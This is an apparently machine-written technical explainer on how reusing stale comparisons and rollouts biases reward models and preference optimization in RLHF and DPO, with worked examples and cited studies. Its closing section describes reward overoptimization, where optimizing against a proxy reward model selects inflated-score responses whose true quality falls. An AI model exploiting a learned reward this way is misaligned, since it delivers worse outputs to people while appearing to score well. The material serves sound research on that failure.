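# Bias from reusing stale samples in preference and reward learning

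## How models learn from comparisons, and how samples become stale

Preference learning is the part of language model training in which developers adjust a model using judgements about which responses people prefer. The judged responses usually come from an earlier version of the model, and sometimes from a different model. As training changes the model, its new responses come to differ from the judged ones, so the dataset describes its behaviour less well. A *stale sample* is a response, comparison or reward from an earlier version that developers keep using after the model has changed.

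Reusing samples saves money on human labels and time on generating text. It can also introduce bias, an error in a consistent direction that adding more samples of the same kind does not remove.

Researchers describe the process using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score, called the reward. The language model is the *policy*, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for all but very short responses, so practitioners work with its logarithm.

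### One round of RLHF

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Lambert still treats that version as canonical in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

It starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model can follow instructions, but it has learned only from examples, not from judgments about which of two responses is better.

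To collect comparisons, the team then sampled between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers matched one another's choices 72.6% of the time, which is well above chance but still means they often disagreed.

Those pairs train a *reward model*, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

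$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are short for r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), and r(x, y) is the reward, a hidden quality score for response y to prompt x. The sign ≻ reads "is preferred to", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters φ to minimise the loss

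$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the dataset, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, and 𝔼 an average over the pairs in 𝒟.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains in three sentences how air scatters light, and response B digresses to the colour of the sea. The reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeller picks A, the pair adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the labeller picks B, it adds −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the next update moves the two scores closer together.

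This loss is averaged only over the pairs in 𝒟, so a reward model can reach a low loss while inaccurately scoring kinds of response that 𝒟 lacks.

In the last stage the SFT model becomes the policy π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, and reinforcement learning raises the scores of its responses. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

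The left-hand part is the average reward of responses that the current policy writes to prompts from the dataset. The right-hand part is a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π_θ, measured in nats. If the reference policy gave two possible responses equal chances and the trained policy favours one nine to one, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The constant β sets the size of the penalty per nat.

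In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the score of each response. If the reference policy gives response A a log-probability of −20, the trained policy gives it −18, and β = 0.1, then the penalised reward of A is 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.3. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token and updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each step small. They added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the learned score while true quality stalls or falls.

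The penalty slows the policy but does not hold it in place. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximises the objective in closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, a lead of one point in reward multiplies the odds of A against B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy that does well on this objective has, for that very reason, moved away from the model that wrote the comparisons.

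Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the best current policy, fitting a new reward model to them, and training the policy again. InstructGPT did this only in part. Most of its comparisons came from supervised policies, and some came from policies already trained with PPO.

### Direct preference optimization

A developer can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the policy takes the place of the reward model in the loss:

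$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average is again over the pairs in 𝒟. The log-ratio of a response, g_θ(y) = log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), is its log-probability under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy, in nats.

In the blue-sky example, A is the winner. The reference policy gives A a log-probability of −20 and B one of −22. The trained policy starts equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives A −18 and B −25. A has gained 2 nats and B has lost 3, so their log-ratios differ by 5 and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.47. The factor that scales the pair's gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.38, because the policy now ranks the pair correctly.

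DPO trains on existing preference data and doesn't require the model to generate any responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this as both convenient and a weakness. In the basic outline of DPO, the response pairs come from the reference policy (π_ref), so they match the trained model at the first step. But Rafailov and colleagues already expected developers to reuse public datasets, and when the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they build the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This narrows the mismatch between π_ref and the unknown source.

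Some recent recipes do not try to match the responses to the model in training. Lambert reports that Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, was trained on preference pairs in which Qwen 3 32B generated the winning response and the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B generated the losing one. The theory is that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which models generated them. Tülu 3, a year earlier, took the opposite approach and mixed in responses from the model in training.

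### On-policy and online

*On-policy* data come from the policy that training is currently updating. *Off-policy* data come from any other policy, which is called their *behaviour policy*. *Online* training gathers new responses while it runs, and *offline* training uses a dataset fixed beforehand. Whether data are on-policy depends on which policy wrote them, and whether they are online depends on when they were collected, though many texts use the two terms interchangeably.

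*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) analyses a setting where data collection is online but the dataset includes off-policy responses. In each round, the learner writes one response with its current policy and another with a different sampling policy. It then receives a preference label and adds the pair to a dataset that keeps all earlier pairs. The second response is off-policy from the start, and by the tenth round, training has replaced the policies that produced the responses in the first nine. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) similarly notes in a footnote that when a method collects a batch after each model update, the batch may contain off-policy data, on-policy data or both.

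A fixed dataset sampled from the SFT model is offline, but it is on-policy for the first DPO update, and strictly speaking only for that one.

Experiments that compare "online" with "offline" methods often change both which model wrote the responses and when they were collected. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave both methods the same loss and varied only the source of the responses, using a fixed dataset for the offline method and the current policy for the online one. The online data were therefore also on-policy, so the results apply to that combination and not to online collection that relies on older responses.

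### Three things that can be stale

The *labelled comparisons* record which responses from an earlier policy were preferred. The *responses used to update the policy*, usually called *rollouts* in reinforcement learning, are the texts that training makes more or less probable. The *judge*, typically a reward model, scores those responses. A judge becomes stale when the policy moves away from the responses the judge was trained on, even though the judge itself has not changed.

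Responses and the preference model that ranks them can become stale separately. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the online method trains on newly written responses at every step, but the preference model that ranks them was trained on the same fixed dataset that the offline method uses. This is also why Tang and colleagues did not think it obvious that the online method would win. In ordinary reinforcement learning, new actions receive true rewards, whereas here new responses receive only rankings from a model with no more information than the offline dataset contained.

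Asynchronous reinforcement learning adds another delay. One set of machines generates rollouts while another updates the policy, without either waiting for the other, so the policy has often changed by the time a rollout reaches the trainer. Many of these systems train on mathematics or code, where a program called a verifier can check the final answer. The verifier applies the same test regardless of which policy generated the answer, so in that sense it does not become stale.

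In the table, "fresh" means drawn from the current policy.

| Arrangement | Labelled comparisons | Responses used to update the policy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, one round | Stale once the policy leaves the SFT model | Fresh, or nearly so | Stale |
| Offline DPO | Stale | Stale (the same texts as the comparisons) | No separate judge; the old labels do its work |
| Online DPO with a fixed reward model | Stale (those that trained the reward model) | Fresh | Stale |
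| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Stale with a reward model; none with a verifier | Stale by one or more updates | Stale if a reward model, not if a verifier |

The top row includes "nearly so" because PPO samples a batch from the current policy and then optimises on that batch. Any step after the first therefore uses responses from a slightly older version of the policy.

### Distance between distributions

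A sample is stale to the extent that the model's current distribution over responses differs from the one that produced it. Calendar age is a poor guide to this difference. Two-year-old comparisons of a model's own responses still describe it well if it has not been trained since. A rollout can be misleading within minutes if training has changed the model in the meantime.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, an asynchronous training method from NVIDIA, keep two quantities apart. *Policy lag* is the age of the behaviour policy in updates. *Policy drift* is the distance between its token probabilities and those of the policy in training. Their method discards a rollout when its drift is too large, whatever its lag. (They also call a batch "fresh" if no update has used it yet, so in their usage a batch can be fresh and stale at once.)

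*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the risk from stale samples depends on the learning rate as well as the lag. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The parameters of the behaviour policy and the current policy differ by the sum of the updates between them, each scaled by the learning rate. The team trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. The largest learning rate at which training stayed stable was roughly inversely proportional to the delivery interval. An interval of sixteen updates thus carried about the same risk as an interval of four at four times the learning rate.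 The experiments control the size of the steps, which is a distance between parameters. To relate this to a distance between distributions, Song and colleagues assume that the KL divergence grows at most with the square of the parameter gap while the two policies remain close.

Even a count of updates is hard to define precisely. *Li²SAO* (2026) treats a rollout that is one update behind as on-policy, which is a reasonable convention. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes systems that load new weights into the generator in the middle of a response, so the response's first and last tokens come from different policies. More updates can then occur while the finished response waits in a queue. For this reason, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) treats generation and waiting as separate sources of lag.

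Distance can also be large before training starts. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a test in which several starting models wrote their own responses to 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses other models wrote. Each model gave its own response a higher probability than the dataset's response in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. These percentages don't show how much higher the probability was. Still, they mean that a developer who downloads such a dataset starts with samples that already fit the model poorly, however recent they are.

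When a developer knows the probability of a response under both policies, they can use the ratio of the two (the importance weight) to correct for the difference between the policies. A single number for the overall distance between them is of limited use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn against using KL divergence to compare different training methods. KL divergence can be large because a policy has changed in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats.

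### The gold reward model

That warning came from experiments with a design common in reward model research. Finding out whether old data have harmed a policy requires knowing the true quality of the policy's current responses at many points in training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, which supplies all the labels, and defined its score as the truth.

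They used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy only and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The gap between the two scores shows how far the proxy has diverged from the simulated truth. Tang and colleagues used a similar setup, with win rates instead of scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names the original experiments as the closest precedent for its own.

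The design's advantage for studying staleness is that the gold model applies the same rule to every response throughout. If a proxy loses accuracy as the policy changes, the cause must lie in the proxy and the new responses, since the labellers' preferences cannot have changed.

Its main limit is that the simulated judge is itself a model, trained on human comparisons of responses that mostly came from supervised policies. If a policy drifts far enough from those, the gold scores for its text become unreliable too, and the experiment can't reveal this because it has no other standard of quality. The gold model and its proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, which probably makes the gold model easier to imitate than people are. Its labels also contain no disagreement, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another less than three-quarters of the time. An effect measured this way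 may well have the same direction with human judges, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

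## When old comparisons bias a reward model

Age alone does not make old comparisons bias a reward model. Suppose the policy now writes a different kind of text but people's preferences stay the same, so a labeller shown any given pair would still choose each response with the same probability as before. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. A reward model fitted to the earlier pairs may or may not be accurate on the later ones.

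A reward model trained on old comparisons can misjudge new text for three reasons. The first is bias in the strict sense, where the model is too restricted to fit both kinds of text, so the error remains even with unlimited old data. The second is non-identification, where the old pairs leave some parameters undetermined and the training procedure sets them by default. The third is variance, where the old pairs determine every parameter, but so imprecisely that small sampling errors become large errors on the new text. Collecting more comparisons of the old kind reduces only the variance.

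### Why unlimited data may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF is biased in this strict sense. The paper assumes one round of training, in which the SFT model π₁ generates every pair. L(φ; π) denotes the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters φ on pairs that policy π generates.

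With unlimited pairs from π₁, fitting the reward model finds φ_old, the parameters that minimise L(φ; π₁). Reinforcement learning then moves the policy to π_i. From then on the reward model has to score what π_i writes, so the best parameters are φ_now, which minimise L(φ; π_i). By the definition of a minimum,

$$L(\phi_{\text{old}};\,\pi_i)\;\ge\;L(\phi_{\text{now}};\,\pi_i)$$

The two sides are equal at the first update, when π_i is still π₁. After that, the old fit is generally worse. More old pairs only bring the estimate closer to φ_old, the wrong target. An estimate that converges to the wrong value as the data grow is called *inconsistent*.

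The inequality still allows equality, though, and the argument needs one more premise to rule it out. Suppose some setting of the parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities for every possible pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when predicted and true probabilities agree, so that setting minimises the loss on pairs from π₁, from π_i and from any other policy. If the old pairs also determine the parameters, φ_old and φ_now are the same in the limit, and staleness causes no bias. The argument therefore requires *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the parameters reproduces the true probabilities for every pair. Ackermann and colleagues assume this in a remark while setting up their notation, and describe their result as covariate shift under misspecification.

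The last step goes from the reward to the policy. A policy gradient makes each sampled response more or less probable according to its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score for that prompt. Wrong scores usually produce a wrong gradient, but an error that adds the same amount to every response for a prompt cancels in the subtraction. Ackermann and colleagues therefore conclude that RLHF *may* fail to reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training. They also derive an upper bound on how much worse the ordinary fit can be than a corrected one, and this bound can stay above zero however much data there is. Such a bound allows for a lasting error but doesn't prove that one occurs, so a worked example follows.

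### An example with one number

Let x measure how much detail a response contains, and let the response's true reward be 4x − x². Detail helps up to x = 2 and then becomes tedious. The reward model is linear, θx, and its only parameter is the slope θ, so it can represent "more detail is better" or "more detail is worse", but not a reward that rises and then falls.

The old policy writes responses with x = 0 and x = 1. Their true rewards are 0 and 3, so labellers choose x = 1 with probability σ(3) = 0.95. The linear model reproduces this probability exactly with θ = 3, and testing it on held-out old pairs would reveal no problem. Reinforcement learning against this model increases x, and the learned score keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall.

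Suppose the policy now writes x = 3 and x = 4. The true rewards are 3 and 0, so the right slope for these pairs is θ = −3. The old model gives x = 4 a 0.95 chance of beating x = 3, but the true chance is 0.05. Its average loss on the new pairs is 2.91, compared with 0.19 for the right slope and 0.69 for a coin toss. A million more old pairs would only make the estimate θ = 3 more precise. The old model still rewards more detail, so its gradient also points the wrong way.

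Suppose the developers notice that a straight line is too crude and switch to a quadratic without an intercept, ax + bx². The truth is now within reach (a = 4, b = −1), so the misspecification is gone. Yet the old pairs reveal only the difference between the rewards at x = 1 and x = 0, which is a + b = 3. Many settings satisfy that equation, and they disagree wildly about the new pair, for which the predicted difference between x = 4 and x = 3 is a + 7b:

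| a | b | Fit to the old pairs | Reward at x = 4 minus reward at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | perfect | −3 (the truth) |
| 3 | 0 | perfect | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | perfect | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | perfect | 21 |

Old pairs cannot distinguish between these rows, however many there are, so the training procedure determines the coefficients. Gradient descent starting from a = b = 0 changes both coefficients by the same amount at every step, because x and x² both rise by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The fitted model therefore has a = b = 1.5 and predicts that x = 4 is almost certain to win. Although the richer model is right in principle, its predictions for the current policy's responses are further from the truth than the straight line's were.

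Suppose the old policy also writes some responses with x = 0.5, which labellers compare with x = 0. The true difference is 1.75, so a/2 + b/4 = 1.75. Together with a + b = 3, this gives a = 4 and b = −1. Unlimited old data would now recover the true reward, leaving only sampling noise when data is limited. That noise can be large, because the predicted difference between x = 4 and x = 3 is 13 times the measured difference between x = 1 and x = 0, minus 24 times the measured difference between x = 0.5 and x = 0. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the measured differences have standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.09, respectively. The predicted difference has a standard error of 2.9, nearly as large as the true difference of −3, and roughly one fit in seven would still rank x = 4 above x = 3. With 10,000 of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.9, and fewer than one fit in a thousand would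 get the order wrong.

A general theorem covers this last case. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that when the model is well specified, an ordinary unweighted fit to the old data is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Once there are enough samples, its excess loss on the new data is of order

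$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

where n is the number of old samples and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fisher information matrix I_S measures how sharply the old data determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much the loss on the new data depends on them. In the example with x = 0.5 included, and equal numbers of the two kinds of old pair, the trace is about 750. If labellers compared x = 4 with x = 3 directly, the corresponding figure would be 1, because predicting that pair requires only the single quantity a + 7b. The developers would therefore need some 750 times as many old comparisons to predict it equally well.

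Ge and colleagues show that when a model is misspecified, the ordinary fit can converge to the wrong answer while a fit that reweights the old data converges to the right one. This suggests a way to tell bias from missing information. If reweighting the old pairs repairs the reward model, those pairs contained enough information, but the model was too restricted to use all of it at once.

A small simulation by Ackermann and colleagues fits that description. The "responses" were points on a plane, the true reward was a wavy surface with many peaks, and the reward model was a neural network with four hidden units. The model ranked points from the initial policy accurately. As the policy moved, the model became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the network to the old pairs, reweighted towards the current policy, made it accurate again near that policy without new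 labels. A four-unit network is severely misspecified for this task, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but is little guide to how large the effect would be in a language model.

### How often each pair appears

In the linear example, old and new responses do not overlap, but under misspecification, bias can arise even when the old data contain every response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO finds the closest available approximation to the true reward, weighting each pair by how many times it appears in the data. These weights make no difference if the policy can represent the true reward exactly, but otherwise they can determine which response ranks highest.

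Their example has three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Training can adjust only one number, t, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so raising a₁'s probability lowers a₂'s. If nearly all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, the fit raises t to reproduce a₁'s one-point lead over a₃, which makes a₂, the best response, less likely. In the limit, the trained policy implies a 0.88 chance that a₁ beats a₂, while the true chance is 0.27. The policy's average true reward falls below that of the reference policy.

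None of this depends on noisy or scarce labels, because Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If the three kinds of pair were equally common, the same one-parameter policy would rank a₂ first. Changing the policy changes how common each kind of pair is, because the policy determines how often each response is compared.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference learning as a kind of voting, reports a theorem about reward models that are linear in fixed features of the response. Even if every annotator compares every pair, the fitted reward can rank one response above another when all the annotators prefer the second. This can happen because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and the fit may reverse a unanimous preference to reduce the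 loss on other pairs.

### Low training error and large regret

Developers see the reward model's error on data like its training data, but they care about the policy's *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) analyses how the two are connected. As Ackermann and colleagues summarise the result, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with a large regret under distribution shift. The shift matters because a policy that kept writing the same responses would only be subject to the reward model's average error.

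An error that barely raises a reward model's average loss can still determine what the optimised policy produces. Suppose one bad response makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Its true reward is −1.5, but the reward model gives it +1.5, and every other response has a true and a learned reward of 0. Only about one comparison in 5,000 involves the bad response, so the error adds roughly 0.0002 to the average loss, which is too little to notice. But under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the learned reward multiplies the bad response's odds by e^(r/β) = e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and so produces it 99.7% of the time.

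This can happen even to a well-specified reward model, although with enough old data the model would learn the right score for the bad response. Under the stronger inconsistency argument, there may be no amount of data that is enough.

A reward model's error can rise sharply even when the new responses stay close to the old ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) states that if the model's scores change smoothly, its error on new data is at most its error on old data plus a term that grows with the distance between the two sets of responses. But smooth scores are not enough. In the x example, the linear model with θ = 3 is right about x = 1.4 against x = 2.4 and wrong about x = 1.6 against x = 2.6, because the true winner changes when the pair's midpoint passes x = 2. The responses have moved by only 0.2, but the model's error (the probability it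 gives to the wrong winner) has jumped from 0.05 to 0.95, while the bound would allow at most 0.35. A guarantee also has to limit how abruptly the correct verdicts change, and a single wrong digit in a text can reverse people's verdict on it.

### Are large reward models nearly well specified?

One objection is that nobody uses a straight line or a four-unit network as a reward model. Ge and colleagues argue that modern machine learning models in general have so many parameters that they can represent almost any relationship, so they are approximately well specified. If that is true of reward models, bias in the strict sense is mostly a theoretical worry.

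Experiments by Wu and Choudhury give some evidence that their reward models were not badly misspecified. They trained the models on top of Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters, using comparisons from one domain, and tested them in another. This shift reduced accuracy. For example, models trained on Reddit answers that a language model had rewritten in formal English reached 71%, 63% and 67% accuracy on the untidy originals from three forums, while models trained on the originals reached 77%, 67% and 74%. Wu and Choudhury also trained models on both domains at once, which a badly misspecified model should struggle to fit. The jointly trained model did at least as well as the one trained only on the test domain in twelve of thirteen tests, which included translation into three languages and a move from short arguments to long essays.

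This suggests that a network of that size can score both domains correctly, and that the model trained on a single domain made errors because its comparisons contained too little information about the other. The experiments involve changes in language and style, which a network can easily detect and treat separately. Two successive versions of a policy are harder to tell apart, so the result may not hold for them.

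A larger network does not remove the other two problems, and it probably makes non-identification worse. A network that can represent almost any reward can also fit the old pairs in many different ways. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much it matters which fit training produces. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind. On the TL;DR summarisation task, for instance, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

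The reward models disagreed once optimisation had selected the responses. On both summarisation and a dialogue task, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Agreement also declined as reinforcement learning changed the policy. All 25 models were trained on the same labels, so sampling noise in the labels cannot explain the differences. The disagreement persisted in larger models, but the largest had only three billion parameters, and current reward models are often much bigger.

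Disagreement between reward models is also an incomplete measure of the damage, because it reveals only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that every model made, such as rewarding wordy replies. These could equally come from misspecification, faulty labels, or models generalizing in the same way where the data leave the answer open.

The theorem of Ge and colleagues is less reassuring here than its title suggests, because it requires data that determine the parameters and a number of samples above a threshold. For logistic regression with d features, that threshold grows at least as fast as d⁴, though they acknowledge that it may be far too strict. With only 2,000 features, it is more than 10¹³ comparisons, whereas OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts.

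### Preferences that no single score can reproduce

Another form of misspecification remains however large the reward model is. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that one score per response can account for every comparison, and real preferences may not have that structure. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that when preferences lack it, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the pairs, even with unlimited data and a reward that can be any function. In this ideal case, according to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. The rivals come from the policy that generated the pairs, so changing the policy changes the scores.

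A question might have three answers, A, B and C. A is long and technical, and 60% of people rank it first while everyone else ranks it last. B is short and adequate. C is poor, and 90% of people prefer B to C. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no set of three scores reproduces these percentages. In the table, a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win.

| How often the policy writes A, B and C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Higher reward |
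|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.57 | 0.60 | B |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |

Under the old policy, much of B's score comes from comparisons in which it was preferred to C. Training then makes the policy produce C much less often, and among the responses it still produces, A is more popular. The old reward model's score for B still reflects those comparisons with C, even though C has almost disappeared. Near-copies can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues report that adding close paraphrases of one response to the comparisons can change the learned rewards, and a policy that converges on a few phrasings produces many paraphrases.

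There is no true score to compare the reward model against, so bias is sensibly measured against the reward that developers would get by fitting the same kind of model to the current policy's own responses. How much the old fit differs from that reward depends on how far people's preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry formula. The InstructGPT labellers often disagreed with one another. Some of this disagreement may be random, which can fit the formula well, but lasting differences in taste generally do not, even if each person follows the formula individually.

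Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly. This removes the dependence on the sampling policy, because the correct output for a pair is the same regardless of which policy generated the responses. The preference model must still generalise to pairs it has not seen, so non-identification and variance remain problems.

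For large reward models, the inconsistency argument is valid but probably identifies the smaller part of the problem. The network is rarely too restricted to score old and new responses well at the same time, and the limits of Bradley-Terry matter most where people really differ. The larger source of error seems to be that old comparisons lack information about new responses. Reweighting cannot supply that information, and more comparisons from the old policy can do so only if they happen to include responses like the new ones.

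### When the preferences themselves change

Everything so far assumes that people would label the old pairs the same way today. But labels can change because people learn new facts, fashions change, or a company hires different annotators. A reward model trained on the old labels can then be wrong even about the pairs it learned from. Suppose readers in the x example lose patience with detail and the true reward becomes 2x − x². The chance that x = 1 beats x = 0 drops from 0.95 to 0.73. A quadratic model that had learned the old reward perfectly would now be wrong about that pair, even if the policy had never changed.

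*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by letting the reward depend on time. In its version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a labeller at time t prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t)). Its variant of DPO multiplies the loss on each comparison by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a comparison from ten steps ago counts for 0.39 as much as one from the previous step. The theory assumes that the reward's total change is bounded, but the change may happen all at once.

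In experiments with language models, the method did better than versions that ignore time if preferences had changed, and about as well if they had not. Son and colleagues created the changes artificially, for example by switching the reward model that supplied the labels. Their results therefore show that discounting by age can work, but not how quickly real preferences change.

When only the policy has changed, the discount on old comparisons should depend on how far training has moved the policy, not on their age. Developers can check whether preferences or annotators have changed too by asking current labellers to judge a sample of the old pairs again. If the proportion choosing each response has changed, so have the preferences or the annotators. If the proportions are stable and the reward model still predicts them, but it fails on the current policy's responses, the cause is covariate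 shift. The sample must be large enough to compare proportions, because labellers who disagree more than a quarter of the time will reverse many individual verdicts by chance.

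## Overoptimization of a fixed reward model

A reward model's errors do little damage until developers select responses by its scores. The simplest selection method is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A response can score highest because it is good or because its score is inflated, and a larger n makes rare, badly inflated scores more likely to appear. Reinforcement learning also favors inflated scores. Each update makes high-scoring responses more probable, so those with inflated scores appear more often in the next batch, and the next update makes them more probable again.

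Gao and colleagues show which answers the learned reward model ranked highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

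### The two curves

To average out such accidents, Gao and colleagues tracked the mean gold score over many prompts. In their main runs, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of their proxy reward models. In other runs, they held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the amount of data. They set the KL penalty to zero except when testing it, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy's mean score was zero.

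They plot the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement learning peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. The constants in this table are illustrative, not fitted:

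| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55 nats | 1.48 | 403 nats |

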